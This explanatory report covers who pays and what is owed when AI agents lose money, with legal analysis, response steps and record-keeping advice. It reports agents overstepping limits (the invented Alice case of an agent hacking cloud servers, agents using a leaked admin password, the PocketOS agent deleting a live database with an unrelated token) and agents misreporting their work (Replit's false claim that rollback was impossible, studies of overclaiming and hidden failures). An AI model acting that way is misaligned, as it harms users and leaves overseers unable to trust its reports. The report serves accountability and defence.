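# Repairing financial harm caused by an AI agent: what is owed, how to reverse it, and how to design for it

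## When an agent loses money: who is involved and who must answer

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions itself, such as paying invoices, placing trades, and making bookings and purchases. When an agent sends money to the wrong place or trades in a way nobody asked for, someone loses money and someone else may gain it. Repairing that harm is partly a legal problem, because someone must determine who has to make good the loss and how much they owe. It is also partly an engineering problem, because card payments, share trades and cryptocurrency transfers differ greatly in how easily anyone can reverse them. Courts and legislatures made most of the legal rules long ago for human agents, ordinary products and plain mistakes, and have only begun to apply them to software that acts with little supervision.

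### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, announced on X that he had given a crypto wallet to a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the aim was to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Days later, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars in the Solana blockchain's currency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on online attention). *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026), a report for the news site CoinDesk, put the value at about $450,000.

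Pash and an X user gave different explanations, which could both be true. Pash said that a session had crashed and the agent had lost its record of what the wallet held. The X user, quoted by the crypto news site ForkLog, suggested that the agent was trying to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw response from another program and sent 52.439 million, a thousand times as many.

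Pash's loss is hard to measure. In its post, the agent gave a figure of a quarter of a million dollars. The price then rose fast, and ForkLog soon valued the same tokens at $440,000. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them all for about $40,000, and they were later worth almost $550,000. These figures differ partly because they were taken at different times. The rest of the difference comes from a thin market, where small trades set the quoted price and selling tens of millions of tokens at once drives it down.

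Repaying Pash could mean several things. If the recipient handed over everything he made, Pash would get $40,000. If he had to return the tokens, he would need to buy about 52 million of them in the same thin market, at a higher price than he sold for. A cash payment for the tokens' value at the time of the transfer might be about $250,000, though Pash probably couldn't have sold them for that either. If Pash would have kept the tokens, he might ask for their later value of $550,000. These options differ in whether they aim to restore his old balance, return the same assets, or put him in the position he would have been in, and the largest amount is nearly fourteen times the smallest.

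### The people around the agent

Several people or firms are involved when an agent loses money. The user is the person or firm for whom the agent acts. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into service, and the provider is the company that supplies the underlying AI model. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the payment, trade or purchase. The harmed party is whoever bears the loss, which may be the user, the counterparty or an outsider who had no dealings with the agent.

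Pash was the user, the deployer and the harmed party, and the stranger was the counterparty. Commercial arrangements divide these roles among more parties. A shopper might use a buying assistant that a start-up runs on another company's model, and the assistant might order from a shop that has never heard of either company.

Real supply chains are longer still. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials, distinguishes between model developers, makers of the tools that agents call, platform providers, firms that build the finished agent, deployers, end users and third parties. One company can fill several of these roles. Each additional firm in the chain may be at fault and can also blame the others.

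### Error, misconduct and bad outcomes

An agent can lose money through an error, through misconduct, or through a properly made decision that turned out badly. In an error, the agent departs from its instructions. Lobstar Wilde's loss was an error on either account of its cause. Giving away the whole holding was outside the agent's bounds, though a small gift was probably within them, since it later sent people $500 worth of tokens for throwing a stone into a river or writing a poem.

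Misconduct means that the agent deceives someone, exceeds its authority or breaks a rule. IMDA's working group built its discussion around an invented example. Alice asks her assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, having told it to check with her before any high-impact action. Her card details are in a cloud document, but the cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the cloud company's servers to get them. The break-in prolongs the downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as high-impact and notes that Alice is asleep, but goes ahead because the class might fill up. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar allegation, that an Australian's agent hacked the booking system of a sold-out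 fitness class and bumped another person from it.

A bad outcome is different from both. Suppose a user tells an agent to put £1,000 into an index fund, the agent buys at the going price, and the market then falls by 10%. The user has lost £100, but because the agent did what it was told, normally nobody has to repair the loss. If deployers had to refund such losses, users would keep their gains while the deployer covered their losses, and no firm could offer an agent on those terms for long.

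Which of these has happened depends on the agent's instruction, not on the size of the loss, and some instructions separate right from wrong more clearly than others. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, contrast a rule that a program can check, such as never sending money to a particular account, with one that needs interpretation, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. "Grow this fund" is closer to the second kind, so a reckless trade made under it can look much like an unlucky one from outside.

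### Why a person or firm must answer

The agent itself cannot pay. In most jurisdictions, only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties or be sued. AI agents are not legal persons, and according to Solicitors Journal, they cannot own property or make contracts in their own right. People spoke loosely of Lobstar Wilde's "own" tokens, but the agent controlled the wallet without owning the tokens in it.

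Attempts to blame the software have had little success so far. A Canadian airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own false statements about bereavement fares, but the tribunal held the airline liable. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which discusses both examples, still considers the general question of who answers for an agent unsettled in the United States.

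Sometimes nobody can be found to answer for an agent, because its deployer has dissolved, died, hidden its identity or never existed as a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls such agents orphans and proposes a registration requirement, so that no agent could do material business without a link to an identified legal person. Registration would give claimants someone to claim against, but that person might be unable to pay.

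### The routes to a claim, and the problem of purely financial loss

A harmed party who has found someone to claim against still needs a legal ground. The usual grounds are contract, agency, negligence and product liability, and all of them can fail in a case like Lobstar Wilde, where money went to the wrong person but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) has long been reluctant to compensate it.

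Contract is the most promising ground for a claim, because contract law ordinarily compensates people for lost money. The parties can also agree in advance what happens when an agent goes wrong. In one of IMDA's examples, a company's agents buy goods all week but staff review the purchases only at the end of it, so the company can negotiate a right to cancel anything bought within that week. But a provider that writes the terms can limit what it owes. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the terms they issued to business customers in mid-2025, both capped what they would pay at a year's worth of the customer's fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer who pays $2,400 a year and loses $200,000 would recover about one percent of the loss. Some countries restrict terms like these, as Singapore does through its Unfair Contract Terms Act. A contract also normally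 helps only the people who made it, so a stranger whose money the agent took cannot rely on a promise between user and deployer.

Agency law addresses the narrower question of whether the agent's deal binds the person it acted for. In the United States it does if that person authorised the deal through instructions or settings, if their conduct led the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, or if they later knowingly kept the benefit. A shop that reasonably relied on the agent may therefore hold a user to a purchase even when the agent bought the wrong thing. The user must then seek the money from the deployer.

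Agency law also fits software awkwardly, because agency is traditionally a relation between two legal persons in which the agent consents to act. IMDA's group considered agency briefly, then gave priority to contract and tort. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that if a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, an operator could reduce its exposure by supervising its agent less.

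A negligence claim does not require a contract, but the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. Unpredictable software strains most of these elements, though perhaps less than it first appears. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, and the exact way it came about matters much less. A firm that runs a trading agent can foresee the agent losing other people's money, even if it never imagines the agent stealing from their accounts. Some of IMDA's group went further and argued that since everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. But that argument is not tied to any particular type of harm, so it would make almost anything foreseeable. Victims recover nothing in negligence if every company in the chain took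 reasonable care, and the group accepted that the break-in in Alice's case might have happened despite such care.

Purely financial loss raises a separate barrier. In England and Wales, the claimant generally needs a "special relationship" with the defendant, in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains this in its summary of a draft legal statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior practitioners and academics whose statements do not bind courts. The final version came out in summer 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) found its position largely unchanged. A client may well have such a relationship with an investment manager who uses an agent, but a stranger whose money the agent takes by mistake will find it much harder to show one.

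American law reaches a similar place through the economic loss rule. In broad terms, a person cannot recover lost money in negligence or product liability unless there was also an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Otherwise, any claim there is belongs in contract. The US Supreme Court adopted the product version for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where ships' turbines had damaged only themselves. Each state has its own version, with its own exceptions, often for professional advice and negligent misstatement. Fraud commonly falls outside the rule, which is one reason it matters whether an agent's act was an error or a deception. Liability without fault is unlikely to solve the problem. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts probably won't impose it on AI companies under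 current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

The European Union has chosen liability without fault for defective software, but for other kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that customers reach only through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made exact by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Only natural persons can be injured persons under it, so a company that loses money has no claim of its own. Article 6 then limits compensation to a closed list of damage:

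- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to or destruction of property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss is not on the list, and recital 24 confirms that it should not trigger liability by itself. A consumer whose agent pays the wrong person therefore has no claim under the Directive. However, compensation covers all material losses that result from listed damage. If an agent corrupted the file holding the keys to a consumer's private crypto wallet, the consumer could argue that the lost money resulted from the destruction of data. That argument is harder to make for a transfer like Lobstar Wilde's, because the tokens survived undamaged in someone else's wallet.

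The European Parliament and Council's Directive bars manufacturers from excluding or capping their liability by contract, but it does not cover the most common loss caused by agents that make payments or trade. Claims for that loss fall under national contract and tort law, which the Directive leaves unchanged, and liability caps may well be enforceable under those laws.

Who pays is a separate question from how much the harmed party should receive. In Alice's case, a court might assign the loss to the company that built the assistant, the model's developer, Alice, or several of them in shares, but the cloud company's lost revenue would be the same whoever paid. The legal ground can affect how a court measures a loss, and a cap can reduce what a claimant collects, but neither determines the amount needed to repair the harm. The rest of this report is about that amount and how much of it reversal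 can restore before anyone has to pay compensation.

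## Stopping the loss and establishing what the agent was told to do

An agent that is still running can add to a loss while people argue about who should pay for it. The first steps, in rough order, are therefore to suspend the agent's authority, list open positions and pending payments, preserve the logs, notify the people affected, and start any claim that has a short deadline. A firm with enough staff can do several of these at once.

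### The first steps, and why they come in this order

Suspending the agent comes first because agents often carry on after a mistake. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the cloud host Railway, Abdelwahab observed that agents tend to keep going when a person who noticed the mistake would stop and ask for help. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) found the same in some models but not others. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each one, and had 12 models continue from there. In customer-service tasks, the small model gpt-oss-20b changed the affected record again without ever correcting the error in 26% of runs, while GPT-6.1-sol, the best performer overall, never did this.

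Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may still hold working credentials or find others. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models restricted accounts and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The password appeared in 106 trials of the main experiment, and the models used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account did not allow. Whoever suspends an agent should therefore revoke its keys and card permissions at the bank, broker or exchange, and replace any other credentials it could have read.

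Revoking the keys does not cancel a queued payment or close a trade, and it may leave a position with nobody watching it. The next step is therefore to list positions and payments from the bank's or broker's records, starting well before the visible loss. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed agent runs. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure showed was two-thirds of the run. They also warn that an agent restored from a saved checkpoint can repeat payments it has already made, so nobody should restart one before the list is complete.

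Stopping a pending payment is usually more urgent than saving the logs, but someone must copy the logs before anyone restarts or repairs the agent. In the Lobstar Wilde case, if Pash's explanation is right, a crash had already wiped the agent's record of its own wallet. The copy should include everything, not just the final message. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 26 of the 58 runs in one collection, a content filter shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

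Notices are more useful once the list exists, because banks and recipients need amounts and reference numbers. But a bank that could still stop a transfer should hear at once, even if the list is incomplete. The recipient should also hear early, since someone who doesn't know a payment was a mistake may spend the money.

Formal claims come last because they draw on all the earlier steps. But time limits for disputing a payment or asking an exchange to review a trade differ widely, and a claim whose deadline would pass before those steps are finished has to be filed first, with the evidence to follow.

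### Closing a wrong position or waiting for a better price

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy 100 shares and it buys 1,000 at £50 each. By the time anyone notices, the price is £48. Selling the 900 unwanted shares now would lock in a loss of £1,800, before trading costs. If the deployer waits, the loss could become a £900 gain if the price rises to £51, or grow to £4,500 if it falls to £45.

Waiting in the hope that the loss will disappear is a new investment decision, made with the harmed party's money. The original mistake is no evidence of whether the shares will rise. A person who would not buy 900 of these shares today at £48 has no good reason to hold them merely because an agent bought them at £50.

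The result of waiting should fall on whoever chose to wait:

- If the deployer holds the shares without asking the user, the deployer should bear the extra £2,700 of loss when the price falls to £45. A rise should benefit the user, whose money was at risk. Otherwise the deployer could gamble its way out of a debt at the user's expense.
- If the user knows the facts and decides to hold, the user should take the later gains and losses, and the claim for the error stays at £1,800.
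- If nobody could have sold, perhaps because the exchange was closed, any further fall is still part of the original error.

Courts in England and the United States generally refuse compensation for losses that the claimant could have avoided by taking reasonable steps, a principle known as mitigation. The steps only have to be reasonable when taken, so a user who sells at £48 can normally still claim even if the price later recovers. Under US agency law, a user who waits without objecting could also become bound by the unauthorised deal. A user who wants to hold the shares while disputing the purchase should say so in writing.

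The deployer should ask the user before selling if the user can answer quickly. If not, selling is the better default, because it returns the user to the amount of risk they had chosen. Dokme and colleagues required agents to tell the user about an error but not to ask before fixing it, reasoning that a fix only restores the user's own state. That makes sense for a phone setting, but selling at £48 does not restore the £50.

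A position can be closed in stages instead of in one order. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for instance, might have raised more by selling them that way. A staged sale still counts as closing if someone sets the amounts and times in advance, but without a schedule it easily turns into waiting. Either way, the deployer should record the first price at which it could have closed the position, since any later dispute over how much money waiting lost will start from that figure.

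### Why the agent's own account is not enough

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the application's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, said that the tool had backups and a one-click restore. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a full review.

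Whatever the explanation, if the user had believed the agent, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. A similar false answer about a payment could make a user miss the deadline for getting the money back.

The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 is a harder case because the agent admitted fault. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken.

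This confession is weaker evidence than Crane suggested by treating it as the agent "on the record, in writing". The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to an accusing question, and a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the act. The deletion command, with the token and the volume's identifier, is much better evidence of what happened.

Even people's statements went out of date quickly. Crane wrote that the most recent recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway had recovered the database. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane also complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab replied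 that narrower tokens existed but the setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. Records of the token settings would resolve this disagreement better than either side's recollection.

Experiments suggest that Replit's false answer was not an isolated case, although they measure different kinds of failure. SecondChance comes closest to this situation because its models resume just after an error. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated customer about the error in 74% of customer-service runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when the researchers had told it that an error existed or where it was. With a plan that described the error, six models disclosed it in more than 60% of runs, but gpt-oss-20b acknowledged 61% of the errors without fixing any. Most of these models were continuing another model's work, so the figures don't show how readily a model admits its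 own mistakes.

Asking an agent to check its own records is also unreliable. An agent told to go through a month of payments and list the wrong ones might well leave some unread and not mention it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line.

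Kaya and colleagues found less outright falsehood. Their small models damaged data in 739 trials. In at least 20% of those trials the models left no usable account, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing a report. Of the 616 reports they did write, at least 4% missed or denied the damage. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks that obstacles prevented them from completing properly. The models typically hid the failure, for instance by guessing results or fabricating files. Prompts designed to prevent this helped only a little.

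Newer models may well be more candid, but a harmed party can't tell from a report alone whether it is accurate. The advice from Kaya and colleagues therefore applies to money too. They recommend comparing the state before and after rather than relying on the agent to identify what needs restoring.

### Proving what the user authorised

Bank statements can show what an agent did, but rarely what it was allowed to do. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

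Vague instructions create a different problem. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes within it. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel, the user may be unhappy but unable to show that it broke an instruction.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to create the missing link for purchases. Google contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how it works when the user is absent, as with an order to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

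1. The agent repeats the task back to the user, who approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no AI model involved. The user confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The user's approval produces two signed documents called open mandates. One sets out what the agent may buy, and the other sets the budget and the permitted payment methods. Both identify the agent by a cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
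3. The agent finds suitable shoes, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this particular purchase. They are tied to the checkout by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that would change if anyone altered them.
5. The firm that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate against the user's limits, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate. If any check fails, they must return an error.
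6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

When the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly, so no open mandates are needed.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and matches the receipts to the mandates. If the shoes cost $140, the records would show that the purchase exceeded the user's limit and that the firms' checks should have stopped it. If the shoes cost $90 but were the wrong size, and the mandate did not mention size, every check would pass and the records would help the merchant more than the user. If the user had typed a size but the agent left it out of the mandate the user approved, the records would show the omission only if someone had kept the original request.

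AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence on which to base their own liability rules, but refunds still depend on those rules, consumer law and contracts. Its specification does not cover dispute resolution or the rules for storing and retrieving the records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that American shoppers have different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depending on whether they used a credit or debit card. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. AP2 would also have done little about a gift like Lobstar Wilde's, because it is built around a merchant's checkout.

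The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to log their actions in real time. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require a verifiable chain linking different companies' records.

### The minimum record

Any deployer whose agent handles money can keep a basic record without waiting for a standard or a statute.

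| Item | What to keep | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words, and any structured version they approved | Whether the agent misread the task |
| Limits | Budget, permitted assets and recipients, expiry time | Whether the act exceeded the agent's authority |
| Data seen | Balances, prices and messages as the agent received them | Whether bad data or bad judgement caused the error |
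| Action | The actual command sent, and the bank's or exchange's response | What happened, whatever the agent later reports |
| Time | When the agent acted, when someone noticed, when someone could first have closed the position | Deadlines, and the cost of any delay |
| Price | The quoted price, the price obtained, and the price when someone noticed | How much the error cost, and how much waiting added |
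| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they saw on the screen | Whether the user accepted the act |

For the shirt, the first, second and fourth rows would be enough to show that the agent had no permission to buy. The record of a trading error needs nearly all of the rows, because the value of a trade can change within an hour.

The deployer should store the record where the agent can't edit or delete it, and in a form that shows any later changes. Copies held by other companies are useful too. While PocketOS was still waiting for Railway, Crane spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

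## Choosing what to restore: the old balance, the same assets, or the position that would have been

Even when it is clear from the records that an agent made an unauthorized trade, the deployer and the user can disagree about what would put things right. Suppose a user holds 100 units of investment fund A at $100 each. The agent wrongly sells them all and spends the $10,000 on 200 units of fund B at $50 each. By the time anyone notices, B has fallen to $40 and the user's holding is worth $8,000. How much the deployer owes depends on what the payment should restore, and often on how fund A has performed since the sale.

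### One wrong trade, four measures

The simplest target is the prior balance, the dollar value of the user's holdings just before the agent acted. That was $10,000, so the deployer owes $2,000 whatever has happened to fund A.

In-kind restoration means returning the same assets, whatever they are now worth. The user gets back 100 units of A. If A has risen to $110, those units cost $11,000. Selling the unwanted B units raises $8,000, and the deployer must pay the remaining $3,000. If A has fallen to $70, the units cost $7,000, and selling B more than covers them.

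The counterfactual position is the one the user would now be in had the error not happened. With A at $110, a user who would have kept the fund would have $11,000, so the deployer owes $3,000. With A at $70, the same user would have $7,000. They actually have $8,000, which is $1,000 more than they would have had without the error, though still $2,000 less than they had before it. On this measure the deployer owes nothing. The later section on profits discusses who should keep an accidental gain like this $1,000.

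The promised position is the one the user would be in if what they were told or promised had been true. If the deployer promised only that the agent would follow instructions, this is the same as the counterfactual position, because an agent that followed instructions would have left A alone. Suppose the deployer also guaranteed that the account would never be worth less than $10,000. With A at $70, the guarantee would have raised the account from $7,000 to $10,000, so the deployer owes $2,000.

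| Measure | What the user should end up with | Deployer pays if A is at $110 | Deployer pays if A is at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior balance | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| In-kind restoration | 100 units of A | $3,000 | Nothing, and $1,000 is left over |
| Counterfactual position | What 100 units of A are worth now | $3,000 | Nothing, and the user is $1,000 ahead |
| Promised position, with the guarantee | What 100 units of A are worth now, or $10,000 if that is more | $3,000 | $2,000 |

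### What happens when payment is late

In-kind restoration and restoring the counterfactual position cost the same in this table because the deployer pays on the day of discovery. The costs differ when it pays later.

Suppose A is at $110 and the user immediately moves the $8,000 from B back into A, which buys about 72.7 units. The missing 27.3 units would cost $3,000 that day, but the deployer takes three months to pay. If A has reached $130 by then, $3,000 buys only 23.1 units. The user ends up with 95.8 units and is $545 short. If A has dropped to $90, the same $3,000 buys 33.3 units, and the user ends up with 106.1 units and is $545 ahead.

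A deployer that owed units instead of dollars would have paid $3,545 in the first case and $2,455 in the second, and the user would have had exactly 100 units in both. Owing units therefore moves the risk of price changes during the delay from the user to the deployer. Adding interest to a dollar debt doesn't protect the user from that risk, because three months' interest on $3,000 at 5% a year is less than $40.

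A user with $3,000 to spare could avoid the risk by buying the missing units on the day they discovered the loss and waiting to be repaid. Late payment is hardest on people who can't afford to do this. The deployer can protect both sides by buying the units immediately and holding them until the dispute ends. If it doesn't, a court may have to decide which date's price to use (see the section on calculating losses).

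In-kind restoration can also miss part of the loss. Returning 100 units of A does not make up for a dividend that A paid while the user was out of the fund.

### What courts try to restore

American tort law aims to restore what lawyers call the rightful position. The fullest recent treatment is in the remedies volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its restatements summarise American case law for courts, which can choose whether to follow them. Its members approved Section 2, which the Institute lists as "Restoring the Rightful Position (Make-Whole Relief)", in 2022 and the complete volume in May 2026.

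An early draft of the volume's commentary, which appeared in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight Restatement of the Law Third Torts Remedies*, described the rightful position as one in which the plaintiff was never injured. Compensatory damages substitute money for that position, while other remedies, such as an order to return particular property, restore it in kind. On this view, $3,000 in cash and the missing units of A are two ways of reaching the same position. The prior balance is a different target unless the harmed party's money would have stayed as it was.

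The leading British statement of the rule comes from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords. Livingstone owned an acre and a half of land near Airdrie with miners' cottages on it. He and the neighbouring coal company both believed that the company had the right to the coal underneath. The company dug the coal out and sold it before anyone discovered that it belonged to Livingstone.

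In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co*, Lord Blackburn said damages should put the injured party "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. He added that courts would treat a wilful wrongdoer more harshly. Livingstone wanted the market value of the coal the company had taken, less the cost of digging it. But his plot was too small to mine by itself, so the coal was worth to him only what the owner of a neighbouring mine would have paid for it. The judges valued it at £171 7s 6d, based on the royalty the company paid for the surrounding coal. Livingstone also received £200 for damage to the cottages on his plot.

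The same reasoning applies when an agent loses thinly traded assets. In the Lobstar Wilde case, an award that followed *Livingstone* would start from what Pash could have sold the tokens for, not from their quoted price.

Contract law instead aims to use money to put the injured party in the same situation "as if the contract had been performed", as Baron Parke explained in *Robinson v. Harman* (1848). Harman had agreed to let a house to Robinson for 21 years at £110 a year, well below its value. He said he owned the house outright, but his father had left it to trustees, and Harman was entitled only to half the rent during his life. Robinson's legal expenses came to £15 12s 8d, and Harman argued that the £25 he had already paid into court was more than enough. The jury awarded another £200 for the lost bargain, and the court refused to disturb the verdict. Parke recognised an exception for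 land sellers whose title turned out to be bad, but it did not help Harman, who had no basis for promising the lease. The general rule still applies in England, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed it again in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018).

Tort law removes the effects of a wrong, while contract law gives the user what was promised. If the deployer promised only to follow instructions, the damages are the same under both. They differ if it promised something better than the user would otherwise have had, as with the $10,000 guarantee.

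Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, gave lawyers the usual vocabulary for this difference. They distinguished three interests that a court might protect after someone breaks a promise:

- The expectation interest is the benefit of the promise. Protecting it puts the promisee where performance would have put them.
- The reliance interest is what the promisee lost by acting on the promise. Protecting it puts them where they would be had nobody made the promise.
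- The restitution interest is what the promisee gave to the promisor. Protecting it means giving that benefit back.

Open Casebook's *Remedies* illustrates them with a builder who agrees to put up a building for $100,000, at a cost of $90,000. The owner pulls out when the builder has spent $60,000 and received nothing. The expectation interest is $70,000, the price less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend. The reliance interest is the $60,000 already spent. If the half-finished building is worth $40,000 to the owner, the restitution interest is $40,000.

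With A at $70, the user with the guarantee has an expectation interest of $2,000. Their reliance interest depends on what they would have done without the deployer's promises. If they would have kept A in an ordinary account, they have lost nothing by relying on those promises. Their restitution interest is whatever fee they paid, perhaps $50.

Fuller and Perdue thought that the case for a court to intervene is strongest for restitution, weaker for reliance, and weakest for expectation. In *Fuller & Perdue*, Klass counts this among their article's familiar theses. They reasoned that if someone takes a dollar from another person, the gap between them grows by two dollars, because one loses a dollar and the other gains it. If someone merely causes another person to waste a dollar, the gap grows by one. A person who misses out on a promised gain never had it, so it is odd to call the payment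 compensation.

A common reply is that a binding promise already gives the promisee a right to performance, and breaking the promise takes that right away. Fuller and Perdue also saw a practical reason to award expectation damages. People who rely on a promise often turn down other offers, and those lost chances are hard to prove. A user who chose an agent service for its guarantee may be unable to show which rival they would otherwise have used or how it would have performed. The value of the promise is then a workable estimate of what they gave up.

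### The measure behind the Moffatt award

The airline chatbot case mentioned earlier shows how easily these measures are confused. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

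An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The airline offered no evidence of any other figure, so the tribunal accepted that one and added airport charges and tax. Its own line items give these totals, in Canadian dollars:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
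| Reduced fare with charges and tax | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88. This was $20 too little, because the tribunal understated the total paid by $10, at $1,630.36, and overstated the reduced outbound fare by $10, at $474.23. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, so the tribunal set out to put Moffatt in the position "if the misrepresentation had not been made". This counterfactual position depends on what Moffatt would have done with accurate information. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Without the trip, Moffatt would have kept $1,640.36 but not had the flights, so the loss would be that price less the flights' value to Moffatt. The tribunal made no finding about that value.

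The tribunal also said that damages are generally the price paid less the market value at the time of sale. Courts often use this formula when a false statement leads someone to overpay. In a 1952 case in the High Court of Australia, a seller's deceit led a buyer to pay £2,200 for a business worth £900, so his loss under this formula was £1,300. But Moffatt's seats were probably worth what Air Canada was charging other passengers, in which case the formula gives a loss of zero. The tribunal avoided this result by treating the reduced fare as the market value, although that fare was a concession to bereaved customers.

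The award therefore matches the promised position. Moffatt paid roughly what the chatbot's statement implied, as if it had been a term of the contract. A counterfactual argument could have justified the same amount, because Moffatt might well have applied for the reduced fare before travelling if the chatbot had explained the real policy. Moffatt first applied a day before the return flight, which makes an earlier application plausible. But the tribunal did not find that Moffatt would have applied in time.

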